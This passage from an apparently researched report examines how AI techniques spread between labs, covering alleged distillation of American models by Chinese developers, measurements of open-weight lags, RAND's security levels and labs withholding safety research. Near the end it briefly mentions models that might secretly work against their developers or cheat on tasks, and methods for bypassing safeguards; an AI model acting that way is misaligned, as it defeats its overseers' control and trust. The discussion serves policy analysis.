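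Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This would fit the warning from Shanghai, since a developer that depends on a teacher model has to collect new outputs whenever the teacher improves.

The alleged scale grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's September report. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

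| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The counts don't show how much of the text a developer used for training or how much its models improved. One programming task can take dozens of exchanges, so a large total may include ordinary use. But the Shanghai team needed only tens of thousands of examples, so even the smallest total in the table could be enough to teach a narrow skill.

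On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". A Chinese industry expert had already called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

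OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which had previously denied developing its models this way. In October The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support this. Models may also give similar answers because they learned from similar data.

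### What the public evidence supports

Anthropic's February disclosure gave totals, the skills each company had targeted and the kinds of technical evidence Anthropic had used to identify the companies. It included one prompt similar to those Anthropic had seen, but no logs for outsiders to check. The American agencies listed the models each company had targeted. Outsiders cannot verify most of these claims, which come from competitors of the accused companies and from a government that is trying to slow those companies down.

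The best public evidence comes from what Chinese researchers have published. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. For a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. These documents show that the practice is common, but they mostly concern small or specialised models rather than the flagship models that compete with American ones.

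Observers agree much less about how far distillation explains China's progress. The American agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the senators that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies but that its importance was unclear from public information. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up.

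Toner's view fits the public evidence best. Measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same flagship model with and without a rival's outputs, and no developer has published such a comparison. ByteDance may offer a partial test. In 2023, its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is right, a large Chinese developer could do without distillation but expected to lose time. The story appeared after the US government had threatened sanctions, when ByteDance had a clear interest in people believing it.

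### How labs and governments have responded

Labs have made their models' reasoning harder to collect. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chains of thought from the start. Anthropic said in October 2026 that, in early results, new safeguards had cut the data distillers got by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also acknowledged that some customers had to change their software and that the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Sources cited by International Business Times UK said the restrictions had pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI's models, so one lab's defences may partly move the problem to another.

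OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is not in itself illegal, but a company that breaks these terms breaches a contract. Toner raised the possibility that recreating a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, but no court has settled the question in these disputes.

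OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete fiercely, but they now share information about distillation attempts. They exchange warnings about misuse, which they can do without revealing how they train their models. Toner said that company lawyers advise limiting this cooperation because of competition law, and she asked the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. She also advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could make American products harder to use and draw attention away from hacking and disloyal employees.

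The American government has raised the issue through its diplomats and threatened sanctions. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. iPress' *Модель, яка "лякає"*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, notes that some commentators see hypocrisy in the American complaints. Writers and artists have sued American labs for training on their work without permission. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East (*New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*) that he thought the problem was unavoidable because competitors will try to replicate the best parts of every new model.

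### Why distillation flatters a developer's own techniques

Open-weight developers often publish a method together with their model's score. If they also trained on a rival's outputs and don't mention it, readers will give the method too much credit. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test. Training on a rival's answers raises the score to 65, and the developer's new algorithm then raises it to 70. A paper that describes only the algorithm appears to report a gain of 30 points, but a lab that copies the algorithm might gain only five.

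The same thing happens with cost. Suppose other labs need $10^{25}$ operations to reach some level of performance and a distilling developer needs only $2 \times 10^{24}$. The developer appears to have techniques with a compute multiplier of 5. If it would have needed $8 \times 10^{24}$ without the rival's answers, then

$$\frac{10^{25}}{2 \times 10^{24}} = \underbrace{\frac{10^{25}}{8 \times 10^{24}}}_{\text{own techniques: } 1.25} \times \underbrace{\frac{8 \times 10^{24}}{2 \times 10^{24}}}_{\text{rival's answers: } 4}$$

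Most of the apparent efficiency comes from computing that the rival paid for when it trained the teacher. The developer is less far behind in capability, but it hasn't necessarily learned any of the rival's techniques. Anthropic used a version of this argument to claim that people wrongly take Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that American chip export limits don't work. Anthropic supports those limits and competes with the labs, but any developer that distils a rival's model benefits from the rival's computing in the same way.

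Huang and colleagues complained in 2024 that undisclosed distillation was giving researchers a distorted picture of the field. They rated the transparency of seven attempts to replicate o1, giving their own two projects the highest scores and DeepSeek's preview no points for disclosing its data or methods. DeepSeek published its method two months later, so a developer's failure to disclose its methods is not evidence that it used distillation.

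The distortion can also spread to researchers who have never queried a closed model. Many academics start from Alibaba's open models, and if those were trained on GPT-4's outputs, a new algorithm tested on them may look more effective than it is. The best check is for an independent team to repeat the work with data it can account for. The DAPO project did much of this for R1's approach, which is good evidence that the method works. But it started from one of Alibaba's models, and nobody outside the company knows everything that model was trained on.

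## How long the lag is, and what the measurements show

A lab can match a rival's score through distillation, more chips or better training data, without learning any of the rival's techniques. It may also learn a technique within weeks, then wait a year for enough chips to use it at scale. A lab can therefore have a short capability lag and a long diffusion lag, or the reverse.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, well within the margin of error. The capability lag was therefore under six months. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its model with about one-eleventh as much computing power as OpenAI used, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Outsiders can't tell how much of this reduction in computing power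 came from OpenAI's techniques, Moonshot's own, published research or training on other models' answers.

The few figures on the diffusion lag itself are anecdotes or guesses. For example, Meta reportedly used DeepSeek's methods within about three months, and Buck Shlegeris estimated that insiders have a 2.5-month advantage.

### How GPT-3 spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched in 2022, is the most detailed study of how a language model's methods and capabilities spread. The estimates of how much GPT-3's published settings and code helped its imitators also come from this study. Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which is a network that uses all its weights for every token and was trained to predict text using at least $10^{23}$ operations.

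He looked for four ways in which a lab could get such a model, or something it needed to build one:

- Open publication: the developer releases a model, dataset, code or method, or allows someone else to.
- Replication: another group trains a new model from scratch with an identical architecture and gets scores within 2% of the original's.
- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
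- Multiple discovery: two groups reach the same idea independently.

Cottier left out leaks and spying because he saw no sign that they had mattered. Public records would rarely reveal them, so the lack of signs is only weak evidence that they didn't matter.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 and share the weights. It took 23 months, and researchers had to apply for access. OPT-175B only just counted as a replication, because it was about 2% less accurate on average across the 14 tests that Cottier could compare. Labs had mostly obtained GPT-3-like models through incremental research before OPT-175B was released. After the release, more people had access to its weights than had ever built such a model.

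The seven-month figure depends on which dates we count. DeepMind built Gopher by December 2020 but didn't publish it until December 2021, so the lag between publications was 19 months. Cottier estimated that DeepMind delayed its paper by nine months and that OpenAI delayed GPT-3's by four. The lag from when OpenAI could first have published to when DeepMind had built Gopher was about 11 months. Current measurements have the same problem because they almost always rely on release dates.

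Computing power was the main obstacle for most imitators, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81, although he noted that salaries understate how hard it is to find the right people. He thought a developer with only about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware that just three to seven labs had. With about $10 million, it could have made more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. Data and algorithmic insights were minor obstacles because data was cheap and developers had published most of the insights.

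DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked the conviction that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that larger ones would be predictably better. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important accelerating factor across his cases, ahead of donated computing power and free software. Similarly, with o1, the news that a method worked seems to have mattered more than the details. But Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that its team had already begun scaling up language models and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". GPT-3 may therefore have sped up work already under way.

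Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either a model with similar capabilities or the pattern of improvement with scale. His 90% range was 1 to 18 months. He also estimated how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 had arrived, by combining three rough answers. The average trend in training computation suggested 25 months early. Allowing for the fact that the largest models usually run ahead of the average gave two months. A passing remark by a researcher at an AI safety lab suggested a year. With the weights Cottier chose, these average out at

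$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

The answers vary widely, so neither estimate deserves much weight. Both do suggest that others would have independently developed something like GPT-3 before long, even without OpenAI's paper.

Cottier also described a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, data and smaller models makes it easier for others to reproduce a large model that its developer has kept closed. His main example is Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for training one model across many chips. Nvidia based the first version, released in September 2019, heavily on GPT-2. OpenAI did not release or explain the software it used for GPT-3, so Nvidia's engineers had to work out how to train at that scale, and they published their results in 2021. Meta, EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and the BigScience research project then all built on Nvidia's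 code, so OpenAI's secrecy about its own software lost much of its effect. An EleutherAI developer told Cottier that Nvidia's code was frustrating to use but very fast.

The study draws on public sources and about 30 experts, and Cottier warned that many of his estimates span an order of magnitude. The study covers a period when OpenAI still published GPT-3's architecture and settings. Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading labs would publish less, which they have since done. His timings are therefore a better guide to how fast labs can build a model whose design they know than to how long an unpublished technique stays secret.

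### How far behind open-weight models are

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI uses its own index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives results on hacking tasks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers a wider range of skills in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) is a smaller analysis that uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

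| Source | Tests | Models or period | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Five subject areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Four subject areas | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
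| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |

These are all capability lags, and they differ partly because of statistical choices. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resamples the test scores many times and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter standard that required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

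CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier. CAISI then finds the American model closest to the Chinese model in estimated ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as American models released only two months before it.

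The choice of tests can therefore change the measured lag by a factor of four. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in choosing flattering tests. CAISI belongs to a government that is trying to slow China's labs, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern with a different method. For each test, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a score such as 50% to when an open-weight model did. The lag was almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily train on, as on public ones.

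One likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for public tests. The private figures also have problems. Some testers protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private test, which may have helped its models reach the thresholds early.

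The lag also varies by skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

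It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. Epoch's average rose slightly, and *How far behind are open models* found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. AISI found that the lag had shrunk for hacking, where open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

None of these methods can show how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, because they have not matched it yet. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, was still significantly below the newest closed models in a joint test by the two institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide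 margin on cyber*. All these measurements came before the open-weight models that Moonshot and Mistral released in November.

### The gap between closed labs

The leading closed labs are much closer to each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026 and scored 155 and 156 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 157, and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155 on 8 April. The differences between these scores are smaller than the margins of error, so they don't reliably rank the four models.

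A lag of two weeks is too short for Google to have seen its competitors' models, worked out how they were better and trained its own, since training alone takes about three months by Epoch's rough figure. These labs must have been working in parallel, with techniques they already had. The release dates alone don't show whether the labs invented those techniques separately, learned them from each other long before, or used different techniques that happened to give similar scores.

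### Why copying may not close the gap

Epoch AI asks, in its essay comparing copying a breakthrough to the four-minute mile, whether labs with little computing power can compensate by copying. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If both sides adopt a technique that doubles efficiency, the ratio between them stays the same. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more.

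Epoch doubts that learning from other labs helps poorer labs much more than rich ones. Rich labs can read the papers of smaller competitors, download their open-weight models and hire their researchers. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others hasn't removed their need to experiment.

Epoch also cites an economic estimate of knowledge spillovers, in which a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms with similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. That effect is large by economists' standards but far too small to make up for a tenfold disadvantage, although Epoch accepts that the two aren't directly comparable. It concludes that copying techniques probably can't offset so large a gap, and that distillation might offset part of it. It doesn't rule out an exception for a very large breakthrough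 like reasoning models.

This argument is about who can compete at the frontier, and it can hold even if techniques spread very fast. If every lab learned every technique the day it was invented, a lab with a tenth of the chips would still be behind. A persistent capability lag between American and Chinese labs is therefore poor evidence that American labs keep their methods secret.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same process more formally. A model's performance $p$ depends on the money $i$ that a developer invests in training:

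$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts money into computation and improves as chips get better, while $f_a$ converts computation into performance and improves with better algorithms. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again.

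The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B two years later. Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient, so most of that sevenfold saving may have come from hardware and very little from new techniques.

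In the simplest version of the model, every developer has the same $f_a$. But a leader with secret techniques has a better $f_a$ than its rivals, so it gets more performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues observed that unpublished advances reached other labs mainly through leaks, parallel invention and researchers who changed jobs.

Pilz and colleagues also point out that followers catch up easily on any task with a ceiling. A test that both models nearly complete therefore makes the lag look shorter than it is. When CAISI tested models on maths problems from student competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

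### How fast algorithms improve

How much a secret is worth depends partly on how fast everyone else's algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That is a yearly improvement of

$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

and the range runs from about 1.8 to 5.3. Progress in image recognition was similar. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year.

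Estimates of catch-up progress can be much higher. They measure how quickly the computing power needed to match a model falls once someone has built it. In a quick analysis in December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, suggested that it might fall by as much as 60-fold a year. He warned that his analysis could contain major mistakes.

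The two figures measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated the trend across the field over a decade, mostly from models whose developers had published their methods. A catch-up figure counts only the follower's own computing, so it also includes any benefit from using a rival's outputs or tuning for the test. At Ho's rate, algorithms would have become about 1.6 times as efficient in the months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot appears to have used one-eleventh as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-5. The remaining factor of about seven could include copied techniques, Moonshot's own insights, distillation, tuning or an error in Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's computing power.

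### What a secret is worth in months

A simple calculation shows how secret techniques can turn into a capability lag. It is an illustration and does not come from a published study. Suppose two labs have equal computing power, but the leader's secret techniques multiply its effective compute by $m$. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

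$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

Suppose that each year computing power grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so $g = 15$. If the leader's secrets give it a threefold advantage, the rival needs 0.41 years, or about five months, to close the gap. If the rival's algorithms did not improve, $g$ would be 5 and it would need about eight months.

By then the leader will have found more techniques. Suppose it finds $r$ techniques a year, each with a multiplier of $m$, and keeps each one secret for $L$ years. At any time it has $rL$ techniques that the rival lacks, so its standing advantage is

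$$m^{rL}$$

The table uses four techniques a year, each of which multiplies efficiency by 1.3. Together they multiply it by 2.9 a year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found. Both labs' effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year.

| How long each technique stays secret | Secret techniques at any time | Advantage in effective compute | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.3 times | 1.2 months |
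| 6 months | 2 | 1.7 times | 2.3 months |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.9 times | 4.7 months |
| 2 years | 8 | 8.2 times | 9.3 months |

In this example, the capability lag is only about 40% of the diffusion lag. The rival keeps adding chips and learning the leader's older techniques, so it narrows the gap in capability even while the newest techniques stay secret. A rival that seems less than five months behind could be using techniques the leader discovered a year earlier.

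A shortage of chips has a larger effect. With the same growth rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be $\ln 10 / \ln 15 = 0.85$ years behind, or about ten months, even if it knew every technique. Most measurements put open-weight models less than ten months behind. Their developers have probably made up some of the difference through distillation, tuning for tests or efficient techniques of their own. Comparing the labs' total budgets may also exaggerate the difference in computing power used for training, because the leaders use many of their chips to serve customers.

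The calculation assumes that a technique has the same multiplier at every scale, which is often false. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the efficiency gained since 2012 depends on scale, and that the largest part came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with computing power. Suppose a technique doubles efficiency in a small training run and quadruples it in one a hundred times larger. Even after the technique has spread completely, a small lab gains a factor of 2 while the leader gains 4. Other techniques can help small models most.

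The calculation's other assumptions are also doubtful, because techniques overlap, rivals often find substitutes, and some secrets leak in weeks while others last for years. A technique may also make something possible that no affordable amount of computing could have achieved before, as long chains of reasoning perhaps did, and a multiplier describes such a technique badly. The calculation helps show how the two lags can differ, but it isn't a reliable way to work out from test scores how long a particular lab has kept its secrets.

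### How quickly secrets leak in other industries

Economists have surveyed companies about how information spreads between them, but nobody has done this systematically for frontier AI labs. The best-known survey, Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), covered 100 American firms in 13 industries. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. Information about processes tended to leak more slowly than information about products.

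A training technique is more like a process than a product, since customers can buy the model without seeing how the lab made it. AI labs may still leak faster than Mansfield's firms did, because many of their researchers live in one city, change employers often and can put an idea into code within days. Mansfield's figures are averages of what firms reported, and a firm may not know when, or even whether, a rival learned its secrets.

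Mansfield's survey measured when rivals got the information, whereas the AI measurements show when they matched a score. In the calculation above, a technique that stays secret for a year gives a lead of less than five months over a rival with the same computing power. Rival labs could therefore catch up in four to eight months even if AI secrets take a year to leak, as Mansfield found industrial secrets did in 1985.

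## Secrecy measures, and what changes when AI systems do the research

A lab that wants a longer lead can try to stop its techniques from leaking. Most ways of doing this also slow its own research, because they make it harder for colleagues to learn from each other.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND produced the most detailed public plan for protecting techniques. They started from an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights and asked 20 experts how it would need to change. Only ten attended a workshop in person in May 2025, and the rest contributed separately. Before the workshop, the experts filled in worksheets about which threats attackers of different strengths could carry out and which defences would work. The team also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature, including records of past thefts.

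The team then combined the experts' yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, one for what attackers could do and another for how well the defences would stop them, and compared the two in a "gap analysis". Where the scores were far apart, a draft security level was probably too weak or too strict, and the team adjusted it.

Each of the five final levels is meant to defend against an attacker with certain resources, and each adds to the measures in the levels below it.

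| Level | Attacker | What changes inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic security, such as strong logins and encrypted disks |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it, and all staff get security training |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and software that watches for unusual behaviour by staff |
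| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, remote work only from approved places, strict rules on foreign travel and reviews of what staff publish |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work on protected techniques and living quarters on site |

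The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and the RAND team thinks many frontier labs may already follow them. Working under level 3 would be closer to working at a defence contractor. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates and might require government help. Some preparations for level 5 could take years, and the team claims only that it could plausibly stop most top-priority operations. The team leaves each lab to decide which techniques are worth the effort.

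The experts consistently ranked human channels as the most important threat, ahead of hacking. They thought employees letting something slip in a conversation or conference talk was a major risk that technical controls can't remove. They also thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, mainly because of the lab's mistakes.

The team didn't count leaks from AI labs or measure how long a technique took to reach a competitor, so we can't use its ratings to estimate the diffusion lag or the capability lag. The choice of experts may also have influenced the ranking. Three specialised in human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. Professional background affected some answers. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were worth the money, while those with intelligence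 backgrounds mostly thought they were essential.

The experts generally agreed that strong measures would help but would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost. Working AI researchers could say a lot about that cost, but the panel had very few of them.

### What compartments cost

The experts did agree that protecting techniques requires dividing the research into compartments and letting people see only the ones they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 4, even an administrator in one compartment can't open the files in another. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

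The benefit is that fewer people can leak a technique. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 500 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.995^{500}$, or about 92%. If only 20 people know it, the chance is about 10%.

One drawback for the lab is that its teams repeat each other's failures. In the earlier example, only one of ten equally promising directions works. If two teams each test one direction per month and share their results, they never test the same direction twice, and both have the answer after three months on average. If they can't see each other's results, the first team to find the answer takes 3.85 months on average and the second takes 7.15. Together they make an average of 11 attempts instead of six, which at $20 million each costs an extra $100 million.

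Researchers also get fewer chances to combine ideas. Twelve techniques make 66 possible pairs. If a lab splits the techniques equally among three compartments, the team in each compartment can see only six pairs, and no team can see the other 48. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the level 5 rule against working in two compartments particularly difficult for AI labs, because their researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

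By the earlier calculation of what a secret is worth, a lab that keeps its secrets twice as long but finds half as many techniques gets no extra advantage, and its models improve more slowly. It also loses ground to any competitor that finds its own techniques.

Companies rarely publish how many resources they devote to security, but Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive and moved the engineers to securing its systems. The drive covered security in general, so the figure doesn't measure the effort of protecting techniques alone. But it suggests that serious security work takes a lot of engineers away from products.

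Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* advises companies to write down which approaches they tried and rejected, because a court can protect a secret only if its owner can identify it. But a thief can copy a written list far more easily than memories spread across a team, so a record that would help a lab in court could also do more damage if it leaked.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

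The best evidence on how secrecy harms research comes from outside AI. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. An order halted the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

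The economist Daniel Gross studied these inventions, and the firms behind them, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also made inventions harder to commercialise and reduced the later work that built on them. Affected firms moved their patenting away from the fields in which they had received orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

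This evidence is unusually relevant because it covers techniques as well as the performance of finished products. But a frontier lab chooses its own secrets and can sell models that use them, so secrecy should discourage it much less than the secrecy orders discouraged wartime firms. The position of outsiders is closer to the wartime one, since they can't build on work they have never seen.

### Safety research that stays inside

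Labs also keep some of their safety methods secret. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave argues for spreading such methods because "we're only as safe as the least safe model". If so, a safety technique does the most good when it reaches the developers who are worst at safety, who are unlikely to have invented it.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, collects accounts from current and former lab staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published most of its safety work and should do more to release it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who also used to work at OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects that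 drew attention to such risks. Anthropic researchers said they had considerable freedom to publish, though teams considered whether a paper was worth the effort.

These accounts come from a handful of people and partly conflict. They are good evidence that labs hold back some safety work but weak evidence of how much or why. According to the essay, ordinary reasons such as a lack of time probably explain most of the withholding.

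Labs also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Customers want reliable models, so a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks is worth money. A lab may also prefer not to publish a safeguard it considers too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the lab wasn't using it. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that described a problem without offering a solution.

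Gleave wants safety researchers to develop techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages. Labs would then have a strong reason to use them, but the inventor would also have a reason to keep them secret. Something similar seems to have happened with driverless cars. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues reported on interviews about why companies were reluctant to share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good.

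Buck and Anders write that very little is public about how frontier labs do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders also lack details about how labs combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities. Those details could matter for judging whether a model might secretly work against its developers. Some company employees moderately changed their views of the risks after seeing inside information, while others said it made little difference.

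There is a reasonable case for withholding some of this work. A method for bypassing a released model's safeguards helps attackers immediately. Some safety research also improves capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, began as a way to make models do what people want and then helped to create the commercial chatbot. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has raised the concern that models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour may learn to predict that they will misbehave too. Withholding may also help because labs that can't copy safety methods have to build their own safety teams, which may understand the methods better.

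Most of these reasons apply to particular results. They don't justify withholding a safety method that gives attackers no help and competitors little extra capability. When a lab withholds one, other labs repeat the work, and some may release models they could have made safer. Outside researchers also have to guess which problems the labs are already working on, so they may duplicate some of the labs' work and neglect problems that no lab is studying.

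Labs could share sensitive results privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. As publicly described, the agreement doesn't appear to cover techniques for dealing with them. According to Business Today, OpenAI's Sam Altman has since called for shared safety standards, arguing that companies don't understand enough about each other's development practices. OpenAI contributes to that problem by leaving safety work unpublished.

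### Two predictions about automated research

All of this assumes that people do the research. There are two opposing predictions about what will happen to secrets as AI systems take over more of it.

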